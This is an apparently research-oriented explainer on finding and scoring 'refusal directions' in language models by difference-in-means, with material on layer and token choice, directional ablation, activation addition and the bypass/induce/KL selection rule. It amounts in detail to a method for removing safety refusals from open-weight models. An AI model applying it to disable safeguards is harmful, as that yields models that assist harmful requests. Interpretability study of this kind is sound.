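The true direction is unknown, so in practice researchers use a split-half check. They divide each set of prompts into two random halves, compute one direction from the first halves and another from the second, and take the cosine between them. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so the dot product of the estimates is about $d^2$, while each has a squared length of $d^2$ plus the noise. The expected cosine between the estimates is therefore the square of either one's cosine with the true direction. With 32 prompts per side in each half, this expected cosine is about 0.80.

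A cosine of 0.80 between the directions from the two halves understates the quality of the final direction. The direction from each half has a cosine of about 0.89 with the true direction, and pooling the halves (64 prompts per side) raises that to about 0.94. Ablation removes a share of the true component equal to the squared cosine, so even a direction from 32 prompts per side removes 80% of it in the example, which may be enough to stop most refusals.

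That helps to explain an early observation by Arditi and colleagues. Their first experiments in 2024 used 512 prompts per side, but 32 also gave good results. They judged a direction by its effect on refusal, and an imperfect direction can still produce that effect.

Joad and colleagues later measured the error directly, at one layer and token position in Gemma 2 9B. They computed a reference direction from 11,872 refused harmful prompts and 8,048 answered benign ones, then drew 100 samples of 32 prompts per side. The sample directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the reference and a minimum of 0.90. The formula then gives a total variance of about 1.4 times the squared true length, compared with 4 times in the example above, and an average cosine of about 0.99 for 128 prompts per side. The paper's split-half figure for the same contrast is 0.92, the square of 0.96, which matches the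 formula if each half also had about 32 prompts per side.

Within single categories of refusal, directions computed from separate draws of 32 prompts per side agreed even more closely, with average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Some of this agreement comes from overlap between the draws. The hate speech category had only 50 harmful prompts, so any two sets of 32 share at least 14 of them.

Directions computed from subtler contrasts are noisier. When Joad and colleagues subtracted the mean activation on answered benign prompts from the mean on wrongly refused benign ones, the split-half cosine was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the standard contrast. If the halves were the same size for both contrasts, reaching 0.92 would take more than three times as many prompts. A researcher who wants to separate refusal from harm needs these subtler contrasts, but the prompts for them are also the hardest to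 collect.

Joad and colleagues also repeated their activation addition experiments in Gemma with up to 128 prompts per side instead of 32. No refusal rate changed by more than 0.04. This is weaker evidence than the cosines, since most of the rates were already close to 100% and had little room to increase.

The formula assumes independent prompts, so 128 prompts that include many paraphrases of the same request count as fewer than 128. It also covers only chance variation within one source. When Joad and colleagues compared directions from their large pool with one from XSTest, the average cosine was only 0.70. The XSTest direction came from 161 refused harmful prompts and 194 answered benign ones. Sampling error of the size they measured would have left the cosine at about 0.95 or higher, so most of the gap seems to come from differences between the prompt sources. After the first hundred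 or so prompts per side, adding a second source is probably more useful than adding prompts from the first.

A researcher can also measure how long a difference vector chance alone produces by splitting the harmless prompts into two random groups and subtracting one group's mean from the other's. In the example, with 32 prompts in each group, this noise vector has a length of about 5, compared with 11.2 for the real candidate. A candidate no longer than the noise vector shows little detectable difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

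### Why the difference in means can be a good direction to edit

In the 2023 EleutherAI post, Nora Belrose gives the main theoretical argument for using the difference in means.

The post assumes that the model reads the concept with an unknown linear function, $\eta(x) = \beta \cdot x + \alpha$, which predicts the experimenter's labels with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. The loss must be convex and must never increase when the output moves towards the correct label. Cross-entropy and hinge loss, both standard for training classifiers, meet these conditions.

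Under these assumptions, $\beta \cdot \delta$ must be positive. If it were zero or negative, the average output on harmful prompts would be no higher than on harmless ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each prompt's output with the average for its set can't increase the average loss. Replacing both set averages with the overall average can't increase it either, since the harmful output rises or stays the same and the harmless output falls or stays the same. The output is now constant, so the original function did no better than a constant, which contradicts the assumption.

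Conversely, any $\beta$ with a positive $\beta \cdot \delta$ can beat a constant guess after suitable scaling and shifting. The labels therefore rule out only half of the possible directions for $\beta$, so only a step along $\delta$ is sure to raise the output. If $\delta$ is (3, 0), for example, $\beta$ could be (0.1, 5). A step of (1, 0) would then raise the output by 0.1, but a step of (1, −0.1), less than six degrees away, would lower it by 0.4.

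Difference-in-means is worst-case optimal in this sense. It protects against the least favourable $\beta$, but another direction may have a larger effect for the model's actual $\beta$. Methods that also account for the spread of the activations are designed to find such a direction. The guaranteed increase can also be arbitrarily small, since the 0.1 in the example could have been 0.001.

Sampling error weakens the guarantee further, because the theorem applies to the true means. A cosine of 0.89 means the estimate is about 27 degrees from $\delta$. The step is then certain to raise the output only if $\beta$ lies within about 63 degrees of $\delta$, instead of 90. With 512 prompts per side in the earlier example, the limit is about 83 degrees.

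In a follow-up post, EleutherAI proved a similar result for erasing a concept. At the layer and position where the candidate was computed, removing the projection on $\delta$ from every activation makes the two means equal. By the first result, no linear function of the edited activations can then beat a constant guess at the labels. Directional ablation goes further, since it removes one candidate at every layer and token position, including places where the difference between the means points in another direction. The theorem doesn't cover those places or determine which of the 160 candidates to use.

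## Choosing the token position and the layer

Researchers first choose which token positions and layers to search, then use causal tests to select one of the candidate directions. The token position affects what the selected vector represents.

### Why the search starts after the instruction

The post-instruction tokens follow the whole request and directly precede the reply, and they also contribute to refusal themselves. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested three chat models on harmful AdvBench prompts without these tokens, so each reply started directly after the user's last word. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 7B, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B, and from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since without the usual markers a model may just continue the user's text.

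The template tokens are also identical for every prompt. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) shows why this matters in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. The method subtracts one prompt's activation from another's and multiplies the difference by the model's output matrix, which normally turns the final activation into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens roughly describe the difference in words.

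Two prompts, one about reading a novel and one about watching a lecture, both ended in the word "dull". The difference between them read as "novels" and "literary" on one side and "lectures" and "students" on the other. When one prompt ended in "boring" instead, the difference had a length of 30 after the first layer, compared with 3 to 5 before, and word endings such as "-ly" and "-er" dominated the readout until the last few layers.

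Averaging over many prompts cancels most of this noise, but it can't cancel a systematic difference in how the prompts end. In the examples that Arditi and colleagues print, one of the five harmful prompts and three of the five harmless ones end in punctuation. If the full sets differ in the same way, a direction extracted at the last token of the instruction would partly represent punctuation, a problem that template tokens avoid.

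### The positions and layers chosen in 13 models

The table lists the selected candidate for each model in the 2024 study. Position −1 is the last token before the reply. Layer numbers start at zero, so "15 of 24" means 15 of the model's 24 layers have already added their output.

| Model | Token position | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −1 | 15 of 24 | 63% |
| Qwen 7B | −1 | 17 of 32 | 53% |
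| Qwen 14B | −1 | 23 of 40 | 58% |
| Qwen 72B | −1 | 62 of 80 | 78% |
| Yi 6B | −5 | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Yi 34B | −1 | 37 of 60 | 62% |
| Gemma 2B | −2 | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Gemma 7B | −1 | 14 of 28 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | −1 | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Llama 2 13B | −1 | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | −1 | 21 of 80 | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | −5 | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | −5 | 25 of 80 | 31% |

Nine of the 13 models use the last token. Gemma 2B uses the token before it, the word "model" in Gemma's template. Yi 6B and both Llama 3 models use the fifth token from the end. In Llama 3 this is the marker that closes the user's turn, the first token after the instruction, and Yi's template appears to have the same kind of marker there. The template doesn't determine the position, since Yi 6B and Yi 34B share a template but use different positions. Some later studies search only the last position, which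 would have missed the selected position in four of these models.

Eight of the selected layers are between 50% and 65% of the way through the network. The exceptions follow no obvious pattern by model size. For the three models with 80 layers, the selected layers are 21, 25 and 62.

The chosen token position and layer come from a search, and the runner-up may have been almost as good. Arditi and colleagues plot the scores of every candidate for only one model, Llama 3 8B. When several candidates score closely, a different sample of prompts could easily change which one the search picks, so a difference of one or two layers between studies means little. Some methods choose the layer by cosine similarity instead of by refusal scores.

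### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares activations at two positions: the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful prompts that the model refused and, separately, for harmless prompts that it answered. They then examined the model's mistakes, which were harmful prompts that it answered and harmless prompts that it refused. Each activation $h$ got the score

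$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

where the two $\mu$ are the averages. A positive score means that the activation is more similar to those of refused harmful prompts. If a position mainly represents harm, answered harmful prompts should score above zero and refused harmless ones below it. If it mainly represents refusal, the signs should be the other way round.

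In all three models, the average scores at the last instruction token tracked whether the prompt was harmful, while those at the last template token tracked whether the model refused it. This pattern appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. A further test included the positions in between and averaged the scores over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only position where, in every model, the scores matched the prompt's harmfulness for both kinds of mistake: refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones.

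The refused harmless prompts are better evidence here than the answered harmful prompts, for which the researchers seem to have used different sets at the two positions. At the last instruction token, "answered" apparently includes prompts that the model answered only when the template tokens were missing. Some of these may be ordinary AdvBench prompts that the model refuses in normal use. Their activations would resemble the average for refused harmful prompts whether the position represented harm or refusal.

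The researchers next computed a difference-in-means vector at each position, using largely the same prompts for both. They call the vector from the last instruction token the harmfulness direction and the one from the last template token the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. This is above chance, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, but far below the 0.92 that Joad and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B between directions computed at one position from two halves of their prompts. Moving the reading position by a few tokens can therefore change the direction much more than sampling new prompts.

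The harmfulness and refusal directions both induce refusal, but most strongly at different layers. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9 and the refusal direction at layer 11. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction worked best around layer 13.

To separate the two effects, the researchers designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing call for different words. After each instruction, they added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. "No" also resembles a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless prompts in Qwen2 moved the answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful prompts, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

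The main comparison is uneven because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all the input tokens, including those just before the answer. At those last tokens, the refusal direction could push the model towards "No" directly, whatever its effect on the judgement of harm. An appendix reports a fairer test in Qwen2, where the refusal direction was applied only to the instruction tokens and had almost no effect on the answers for harmful prompts. This supports the claim that the two directions do different things, though opposite effects would have been stronger evidence. The researchers also had to adapt the wording of the question to each model, because the models sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original instruction.

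The harmfulness direction depends more on the topic of the prompts than the refusal direction does. The researchers computed separate directions for different categories of harm in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The researchers also subtracted harmfulness directions from the model's activations on prompts about hate, harassment and violence, and counted how often it answered "No". It did so 100% of the time with the direction from the same category or from adult content, 32% with the direction from political campaigning, and 52% with an average over all categories. A narrow set of harmful prompts is therefore a bigger problem for a direction read at the end of the instruction.

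Another result suggests that the two positions aren't cleanly divided between harm and refusal. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests, then compared the harmful prompts that the models now answered with harmless ones. The difference-in-means vector between these groups at the last template token still induced refusal at high rates. The models answered both groups, so a position that represented only refusal should have shown little difference between them. The last template token must therefore still carry information linked to harm, even when the model no longer acts on it.

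The standard search excludes the last instruction token, where the evidence for a harmfulness direction is strongest. But in Llama 3 it selects a direction from the very next token, which may have a larger harmfulness component than a direction from the end of the template. Researchers can check this by extracting one vector at the last instruction token and another at the end of the template, then comparing the selected direction with each.

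### The first word of the reply

At the last template token, the model is about to produce the first word of its reply. The Llama and Gemma models usually begin refusals with "I", as in "I cannot", but begin replies to harmless prompts in many other ways. The difference-in-means vector at this position therefore probably includes a component that simply predicts "I".

Tuomi found this kind of effect in factual prompts. At the word "Japan", the phrases "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan" lead to the same prediction for the next word, "is". The difference between their activations reads as words about places on one side and words about money on the other. One token later, after "is", the predictions diverge, and the difference reads as the predicted answers, with "Tokyo" and "London" on one side and "yen" and "dollar" on the other. Tuomi doesn't test refusal, so extending the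 result to refusal directions is an inference.

At the end of the network, the effect follows from the algebra. Let $w_t$ be the vector in the output matrix that gives token $t$ its score. Ignoring the final rescaling step, the score is $w_t \cdot x$, so the average score of $t$ on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones is

$$w_t \cdot \mu_{\text{harmful}} - w_t \cdot \mu_{\text{harmless}} = w_t \cdot r$$

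If "I" has an average score of 14 on harmful prompts and 6 on harmless ones, then $r$ must satisfy $w_{\text{I}} \cdot r = 8$. Earlier layers have no such constraint, but the effect can still appear there. In Phi-2, the difference between "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" decodes to food words from layer 8 of 32 onward, a shallower depth than any in the table above.

Earlier template positions should have less of this problem, because the template fixes the next token. In Llama 3, the same header marker always follows the marker that closes the user's turn, and in Gemma, a line break always follows the word "model". The directions for Gemma 2B, Yi 6B and the Llama 3 models come from such positions. The other nine come from the last position, where the first word of the reply matters most. Using an earlier position doesn't completely solve the problem, because its activations may already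 contain information about the reply that later tokens use.

A first-word component can inflate a candidate's score, because the refusal metric measures the probability of the words that typically open a refusal, such as "I". A vector that only suppressed "I" would appear to remove refusal, even if the model still refused with a sentence starting with "Unfortunately". Existing refusal directions seem to contain more than the first word. Gemma 7B's direction comes from the last token, yet adding it also made the model invent a reason for refusing to discuss yoga, which a higher probability of "I" alone wouldn't explain.

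A simple check is to compute the cosine between the candidate and the output vector of each common opening word. In a large vocabulary, some tokens will line up with any vector by chance. Tuomi uses a threshold for the squared cosine that allows for this:

$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{d + 2\ln(2V)}$$

Here $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $d$ is the number of coordinates in an activation. For Llama 3 8B, with 128,256 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, the threshold is about 0.6%, or a cosine of 0.08. If the value for "I" is above the threshold, the researcher can remove that word's component from the candidate and repeat the causal tests. A low cosine is less informative, because later layers may convert a quite different direction into a prediction of "I".

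### Why the search leaves out the last layers

Arditi and colleagues excluded candidates from the last fifth of the network, keeping only layers with an index below 0.8 times the number of layers, because they wanted a higher-level feature. Late activations are close to the model's output, so a candidate there may mostly consist of the output vectors for words such as "I" and "As". Ablating it would stop the model from producing those words and lower the refusal metric, but it might not affect what leads the model to refuse.

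In Llama 3 8B, this cut-off leaves layers 0 to 25 and removes 30 of the 160 candidates. The 80% figure is a rule of thumb, since a model may start preparing its output earlier or later. It may have influenced the result for Qwen 72B, where the selected direction comes from layer 62 and the last permitted layer is 63. Repeating the search with cut-offs of 70% and 90% would show how much the choice matters. If the selected layer is close to the cut-off each time, the direction may mainly reflect the output the model is preparing.

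### Which layers the direction acts through

Directional ablation acts at every layer, so its success doesn't show which layers matter. One of the 2024 researchers later tested this in Qwen 1.8B, where the direction comes from layer 15 of 24, by ablating the direction from each possible starting layer to the end of the network. Ablating before about layer 14 or after about layer 17 added little. Ablating only at layers 14 to 17 worked roughly as well as ablating at every layer.

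Plausibly, the model writes little of the direction before layer 14, and by layer 17 other components have already used it to prepare the reply. The layer chosen by the search falls within this window, which suggests the search found a layer where the direction matters. But this result comes from one small model, so the test is worth repeating for each new model, especially when the chosen layer is as late as it is in Qwen 72B.

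A 2026 replication on Llama 3.1 8B compared using one direction at all layers with using a separate direction for each layer. It took activations at the marker that closes the user's turn, using 297 harmful prompts that the model refused and 297 harmless ones. The most effective single layer was layer 12, as in the 2024 study of Llama 3 8B, although the two studies used different prompts and selection methods. The replication then tested three kinds of ablation on 100 harmful prompts.

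| Directions removed | Prompts no longer refused | Average refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, skipping layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

The methods appear equivalent in the first column of results but not in the second. If the scores are log-odds, as in the 2024 study, −3.67 means a probability of about 2% that the reply opens with a refusal word, and −0.98 means about 27%. The replication always chose the most probable next token, so neither probability was high enough to produce a refusal. With random sampling, the difference in refusal rates could be large. Layer 12's direction therefore seems to work better across the network than each layer's own direction.

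The result without layer 12 is limited evidence that layer 12 isn't needed and that refusal is spread redundantly over the layers. Ablation at layer 13 can remove much of what passed through layer 12 in the residual stream, particularly if the directions at the two layers are similar. Leaving out a wider block, such as layers 10 to 15, would be a stronger test.

### Which components write the direction

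Because the residual stream is a running sum, a difference-in-means vector is also a sum, with one term for each earlier attention or MLP component. Dividing a component's projection on the refusal direction by the direction's length gives its share:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

Here $r_c$ is the component's average output on harmful prompts minus its average output on harmless ones. Suppose the direction is (4, 0) and three components contribute (3, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0). Their shares are 0.75, 0.5 and −0.25, which add up to 1. A negative share means that $r_c$ points at least partly opposite to the direction.

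In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction at the last template token of every layer in Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B, Phi-4 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2. For each model, they kept the direction whose ablation led to harmful replies most often. The percentage depths they report imply layers 13, 19, 14 and 17 respectively, all near the middle of the network. They chose these layers using test-set results, so the success rates are probably somewhat optimistic.

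Attention components made the largest individual contributions in all four models. This makes sense at a template token, since only attention can move information from the instruction to that position. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that the eight attention heads that write most to the direction normally attend to the instruction. MLP contributions were smaller and spread over more layers. In Qwen3, the MLPs at layers 12 and 14 had negative shares.

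A component's share of the direction doesn't establish how much it matters for refusal. Siu and colleagues tested which components matter by removing the direction from the outputs of selected components instead of from the residual stream. They started with all the components before the chosen layer and dropped from this set those that contributed least to reducing the projection on the direction. They then dropped more, one at a time, until dropping another would have reduced the success rate by over five percentage points.

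The remaining sets contained 28 to 48% of the components and kept 88 to 101% of the original effect. In Gemma, the set contained 13 of the 27 components, ranging from layer 4 to layer 12. A candidate from layer 8 would miss what the later components add, which helps explain why candidates from early layers tend to be weak.

Siu and colleagues also removed the direction from only the components they had dropped. This produced harmful replies on 1.6% of prompts in Gemma and 3.3% in Phi-4, but on 17.8% in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen3. The dropped components therefore still contribute substantially to refusal, at least in Qwen3. The selected sets account for only 50 to 63% of the direction, and many small contributions make up the rest.

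Limiting the intervention to fewer components can also reduce side effects. In Phi-4, removing the direction from every earlier component lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 28 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Removing it only from the selected components, and only in about half of the coordinates, lowered accuracy by at most two points on either test. The other three models lost little accuracy under either intervention.

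The paper's second claim, that the direction is concentrated in about half of the coordinates, is less convincing. Between 51 and 54% of the coordinates contained 95% of the direction's squared length, but a vector of independent, normally distributed random numbers would need about 55%, so the direction is hardly more concentrated than that. As a control, the researchers rotated the direction at random, and it lost nearly all its effect. But a random rotation also produces a different direction, which alone could explain the loss.

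### Models that reason before they reply

If a model writes out its reasoning before replying, the template is followed by the reasoning instead of the reply. The first token of the reasoning may be the same whether or not the model eventually refuses. This removes much of the first-word problem, but it also makes the refusal metric uninformative at the end of the template, since the model may not settle on a refusal until hundreds of tokens into its reasoning.

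The closest equivalent to the last template token is the end of the reasoning. Many reasoning models produce a fixed marker there, so the token is still the same for every prompt, and it comes after both the request and the reasoning. However, reading activations at this marker requires the model to generate its reasoning for each prompt, which takes far longer than a single forward pass. The reasoning can also vary between runs, so one sample per prompt may not be enough.

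The reasoning may also state that the model should refuse. A direction from the closing marker could then represent that written conclusion, while a direction from the end of the template could represent the features of the request that led to it. A researcher can extract candidates at both positions and test how each affects the final reply. Ablating a candidate only during the reasoning, and separately only during the reply, would help show when it has its effect. Some models let users switch reasoning off, which makes the standard procedure possible again, but the resulting direction needs a separate test with reasoning on.

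## Scoring candidates by removing and adding them

In Llama 3 8B, leaving out the last fifth of the layers reduces the 160 candidate directions to 130. To choose among them, researchers run the model with each candidate removed from its activations, run it again with the candidate added, and measure how the chance of a refusal changes.

### Separating prompts and controlling refusal

Even if harmful and harmless prompts lie far apart along a candidate direction, that direction may not influence the reply. Choosing the candidate with the greatest separation would take less compute, since it requires no interventions, but it wouldn't test for this influence.

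Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a clear example in Gemma 2 2B, which usually makes up answers to questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". They collected activations for 50 such questions and 50 about real things. The difference-in-means direction separated the two sets with an AUC of 1.000, so every question about an invented thing scored higher than every question about a real one. Yet adding this direction made the model decline fewer questions about invented things, rather than more, as the separation would suggest.

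EleutherAI's theorem doesn't rule this out. It covers only linear functions that predict the labels, and Gemma's tendency to decline poorly predicts whether an entity exists, since the model invents answers to most questions about fake entities. The difference-in-means direction also had a cosine of −0.06 with the direction the researchers used to produce refusals, so it barely pushed the model towards declining.

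The same paper also examines Gemma's habit of wrapping JSON output in code-block markers. A single direction both distinguished wrapped from clean output and, when added at layers 20 to 25 of 26, removed the markers every time. None of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect. However, the researchers built this direction from the output vectors of the two competing first tokens and added it just before the output, so it probably acts on the choice of token itself.

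The paper's most general claim has weaker support. In four models, a direction for detecting invented entities had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.20 with the refusal direction, and the paper treats this as a stable property of language models. But both directions come from hand-picked lists of opening words, and the lists overlap. "I" counts positively in both, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. If all the words had perpendicular output vectors of equal length, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11.

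Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, provide broader evidence. For truthfulness and for sentiment, they computed a series of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} r$$

where $r$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction suited to classification, because it puts less weight on noisy coordinates. A large $\lambda$ gives plain difference-in-means. The researchers then added each direction at the strength that caused a fixed amount of change on unrelated text, so that no direction could win just by disturbing the model more.

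In all three models tested, the best steering direction differed from the best classifier and was closer to difference-in-means. For truthfulness, the best classifier changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as difference-in-means did. For sentiment, the best classifier and difference-in-means were about equally effective.

Suppose, for example, that the two class means differ by (4, 1), and the standard deviations within each class are 8 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second. A classifier relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, where the means are two standard deviations apart. But if the later layers use only the first coordinate, a step along the classifier's direction does almost nothing, while a step along (4, 1) works well.

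*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar failure in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts with conflicting formatting instructions. The direction that best separated the activations scored only 0.156 on the main measure of steering success and caused refusals and repetition, while the average of four trained classifiers scored 0.530.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets and found that steering works better for behaviours whose activations are well separated along the difference-in-means line. It compared different behaviours, whereas Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for the same behaviour. Choosing a refusal direction is closer to what Sadeghi and Becker did, although neither study ranked refusal candidates from different layers. Separation could help to shortlist candidates, but several may separate the prompts perfectly,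 and separation couldn't then be used to rank them.

### Removing and adding a direction

Directional ablation replaces an activation $x$ with $x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is the candidate scaled to length one. Activation addition replaces $x$ with $x + r$, where $r$ is the candidate at its original length.

In the first example of difference-in-means, the harmful prompts had projections of 3, 5 and 4, the harmless ones had projections of 1, 0 and 2, and the vector had a length of 3. Ablation sets all six projections to zero. Adding the vector to the harmless activations raises their projections to 4, 3 and 5, the same range as the harmful prompts.

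*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) calls ablation the necessity test and addition the sufficiency test. The direction is necessary for refusal if removing it stops the model from refusing harmful prompts, and sufficient if adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

A candidate can pass one test and fail the other. Ablating a direction that carries general information about the request might stop refusals because the model no longer represents what the user wants, but adding that direction wouldn't necessarily cause any. The 11 directions that Joad and colleagues added to Gemma 2 all caused refusal, but ablating any one of them left most refusals in place, presumably because the model had other ways to refuse.

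Subtracting the vector also suppresses refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that it works about as well as ablation on harmful prompts but does more damage elsewhere. In the example, subtraction moves the harmful projections to 0, 2 and 1, which is normal for harmless prompts. But it moves the harmless projections to −2, −3 and −1, where the model's activations don't usually lie.

The researchers measured this damage with cross-entropy loss, which rises when a model assigns lower probability to the text. On replies that each model had originally written itself, ablation raised the loss by 0.003 to 0.068 across the 13 models, and subtraction raised it by 0.10 to 0.60. In Llama 3 8B, the loss was 0.195 without intervention, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction.

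### Why ablation acts at every layer and addition at one

Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction at every token, at the start of each layer and between its attention and MLP parts. They also add it at every token, but only at the layer it came from. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) describes ablating the direction at all layers and subtracting it at one as common practice.

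Ablation has to be repeated because later layers can add the direction back. Suppose ablation at layer 12 reduces an activation's projection onto the direction from 6 to 0. If the next three layers add 2, 1 and 2, the projection is back at 5, and the model may still refuse. Repeating the ablation prevents this and never removes too much, because ablation subtracts nothing when the projection is already zero.

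The vector needs to be added at only one layer, since it usually stays in the residual stream afterward. Adding a vector of length 3 at 20 successive layers would shift the activation by up to 60, far beyond the range of real harmful prompts. The vector's length is also appropriate only for the layer it was extracted from.

Ablation therefore tests whether refusal survives when the direction is removed throughout the network, while addition tests whether adding it at one layer is enough to cause refusal. A candidate could do well under ablation mainly because its direction matters at some other layer. Ablating a narrower range of layers would reveal this, as in Qwen 1.8B, where layers 14 to 17 accounted for most of the effect. Some methods edit a single layer, including affine concept editing, which moves the projection to a harmless baseline instead of zero. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues,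 2025) compares affine concept editing with ablation at all layers.

### The refusal metric

The most direct way to measure refusal is to generate a full reply and read it, but this is slow when there are 130 candidates. Arditi and colleagues instead look at the probabilities for the first token of the reply. For each model family, they list the tokens that usually open a refusal. In Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Yi this is just "I", and in Qwen it is "I" and "As", as in "As an AI". The probability of refusal is approximately

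$$P = \sum_{t \in R} p_t$$

where $R$ is the list and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. The refusal metric is the log-odds of this probability:

$$m = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

A score of 0.126 means a probability of about 53%, and a score of −4.4 means about 1.2%. Log-odds make differences between extreme probabilities easier to see. Probabilities of 1% and 0.01% both look like zero on a graph, but their scores are −4.6 and −9.2.

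Each measurement takes one forward pass. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, each candidate needs 96 passes: 32 with the candidate ablated on harmful prompts, 32 with it added on harmless ones, and 32 with it ablated on harmless ones. For Llama 3 8B, the total is about 12,500 passes. Arditi and colleagues report that the whole selection takes about an hour for their largest models, which have 72 billion parameters.

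*Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the same metric for models that accept images, because it reveals shifts that a count of refusals would miss. The metric's weakness is that a reply can open with "I" without being a refusal, or be a refusal without opening with a listed token.

Averaging log-odds across prompts can let a few very negative scores hide prompts that the model still refuses. Suppose two prompts have scores of −14 and 5.2 under ablation. Their average is −4.4, which corresponds to a 1.2% chance of refusal. But the model almost never refuses the first prompt and refuses the second about 99% of the time, so the true average is about 50%. Reporting how many prompts still score above zero would reveal such cases without running the model again.

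### The three scores

The selection uses three averages over the validation prompts:

- The bypass score is the mean refusal metric on harmful prompts while the candidate is ablated. Lower is better.
- The induce score is the mean refusal metric on harmless prompts while the candidate is added. Higher is better.
- The KL score measures how far ablation changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Lower is better.

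The KL score is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence at the last token before the reply. If $p_t$ is the normal probability of token $t$ and $q_t$ its probability under ablation, the divergence for one prompt is

$$\sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Suppose a model normally opens its reply with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Here" 10% of the time. If ablation changes these figures to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.037. If it changes them to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.116.

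### The selection rule

Arditi and colleagues choose the candidate with the lowest bypass score, provided that

1. its induce score is above 0,
2. its KL score is below 0.1, and
3. its layer number is below 0.8 times the number of layers.

The induce condition excludes candidates that don't cause refusal on their own. Earlier filtering removed every harmless prompt with a score above zero, so the average starts below zero, and a candidate can pass only by raising it. The condition doesn't measure the size of the rise, so going from −10 to 0.1 and going from −1 to 0.1 both count as a pass, even though the first is a much larger effect.

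Two later papers, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), define the induce score as a refusal rate but still require it to be above 0, which would make the condition far weaker. A candidate that caused a single refusal in 32 prompts would pass, whereas with log-odds the threshold corresponds to a probability of one half. Both papers may well have used log-odds in practice, since they follow the 2024 method, but a researcher working from their descriptions could select a different direction.

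The KL condition excludes candidates whose removal disrupts ordinary replies. A badly damaged model might stop refusing because it no longer produces sensible text, and the bypass score can't distinguish this from a real loss of refusal. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports a steering direction that scored 0.276 on an automatic measure of success, higher than the 0.156 above, even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.

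The KL score covers only the first token of the reply, so it would miss damage that appears later. It is also an average, so it can hide a large change on a single prompt. A divergence of 3 on one prompt and 0 on the other 31 gives a score of 0.094, which passes.

The layer condition excludes candidates that may work only by blocking words such as "I". Arditi and colleagues also tested for this in Llama 3 8B. With the selected direction removed, the model could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked to, so the removal hadn't simply blocked those words.

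### A worked choice

Consider four candidates in a model with 32 layers, where the rule allows layers 0 to 25.

| Candidate | Bypass | Induce | KL | Layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | 4 | 0.05 | 13 | selected |
| B | −11 | 3 | 0.30 | 15 | KL too high |
| C | −12 | 2 | 0.08 | 28 | layer too late |
| D | −10 | −0.5 | 0.04 | 18 | induce too low |

Candidate A has the weakest bypass score of the four, but it is the only one that meets all three conditions. Ablating B changes ordinary replies too much. C comes from a layer too close to the output. Adding D raises the probability of refusal to only about 38%.

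The rule loses very little by choosing A. A's bypass score corresponds to a refusal probability of about 0.012%, compared with 0.0006% for C, so a user would hardly ever see a refusal with either. When bypass scores are this low, side effects matter much more than the differences between the scores.

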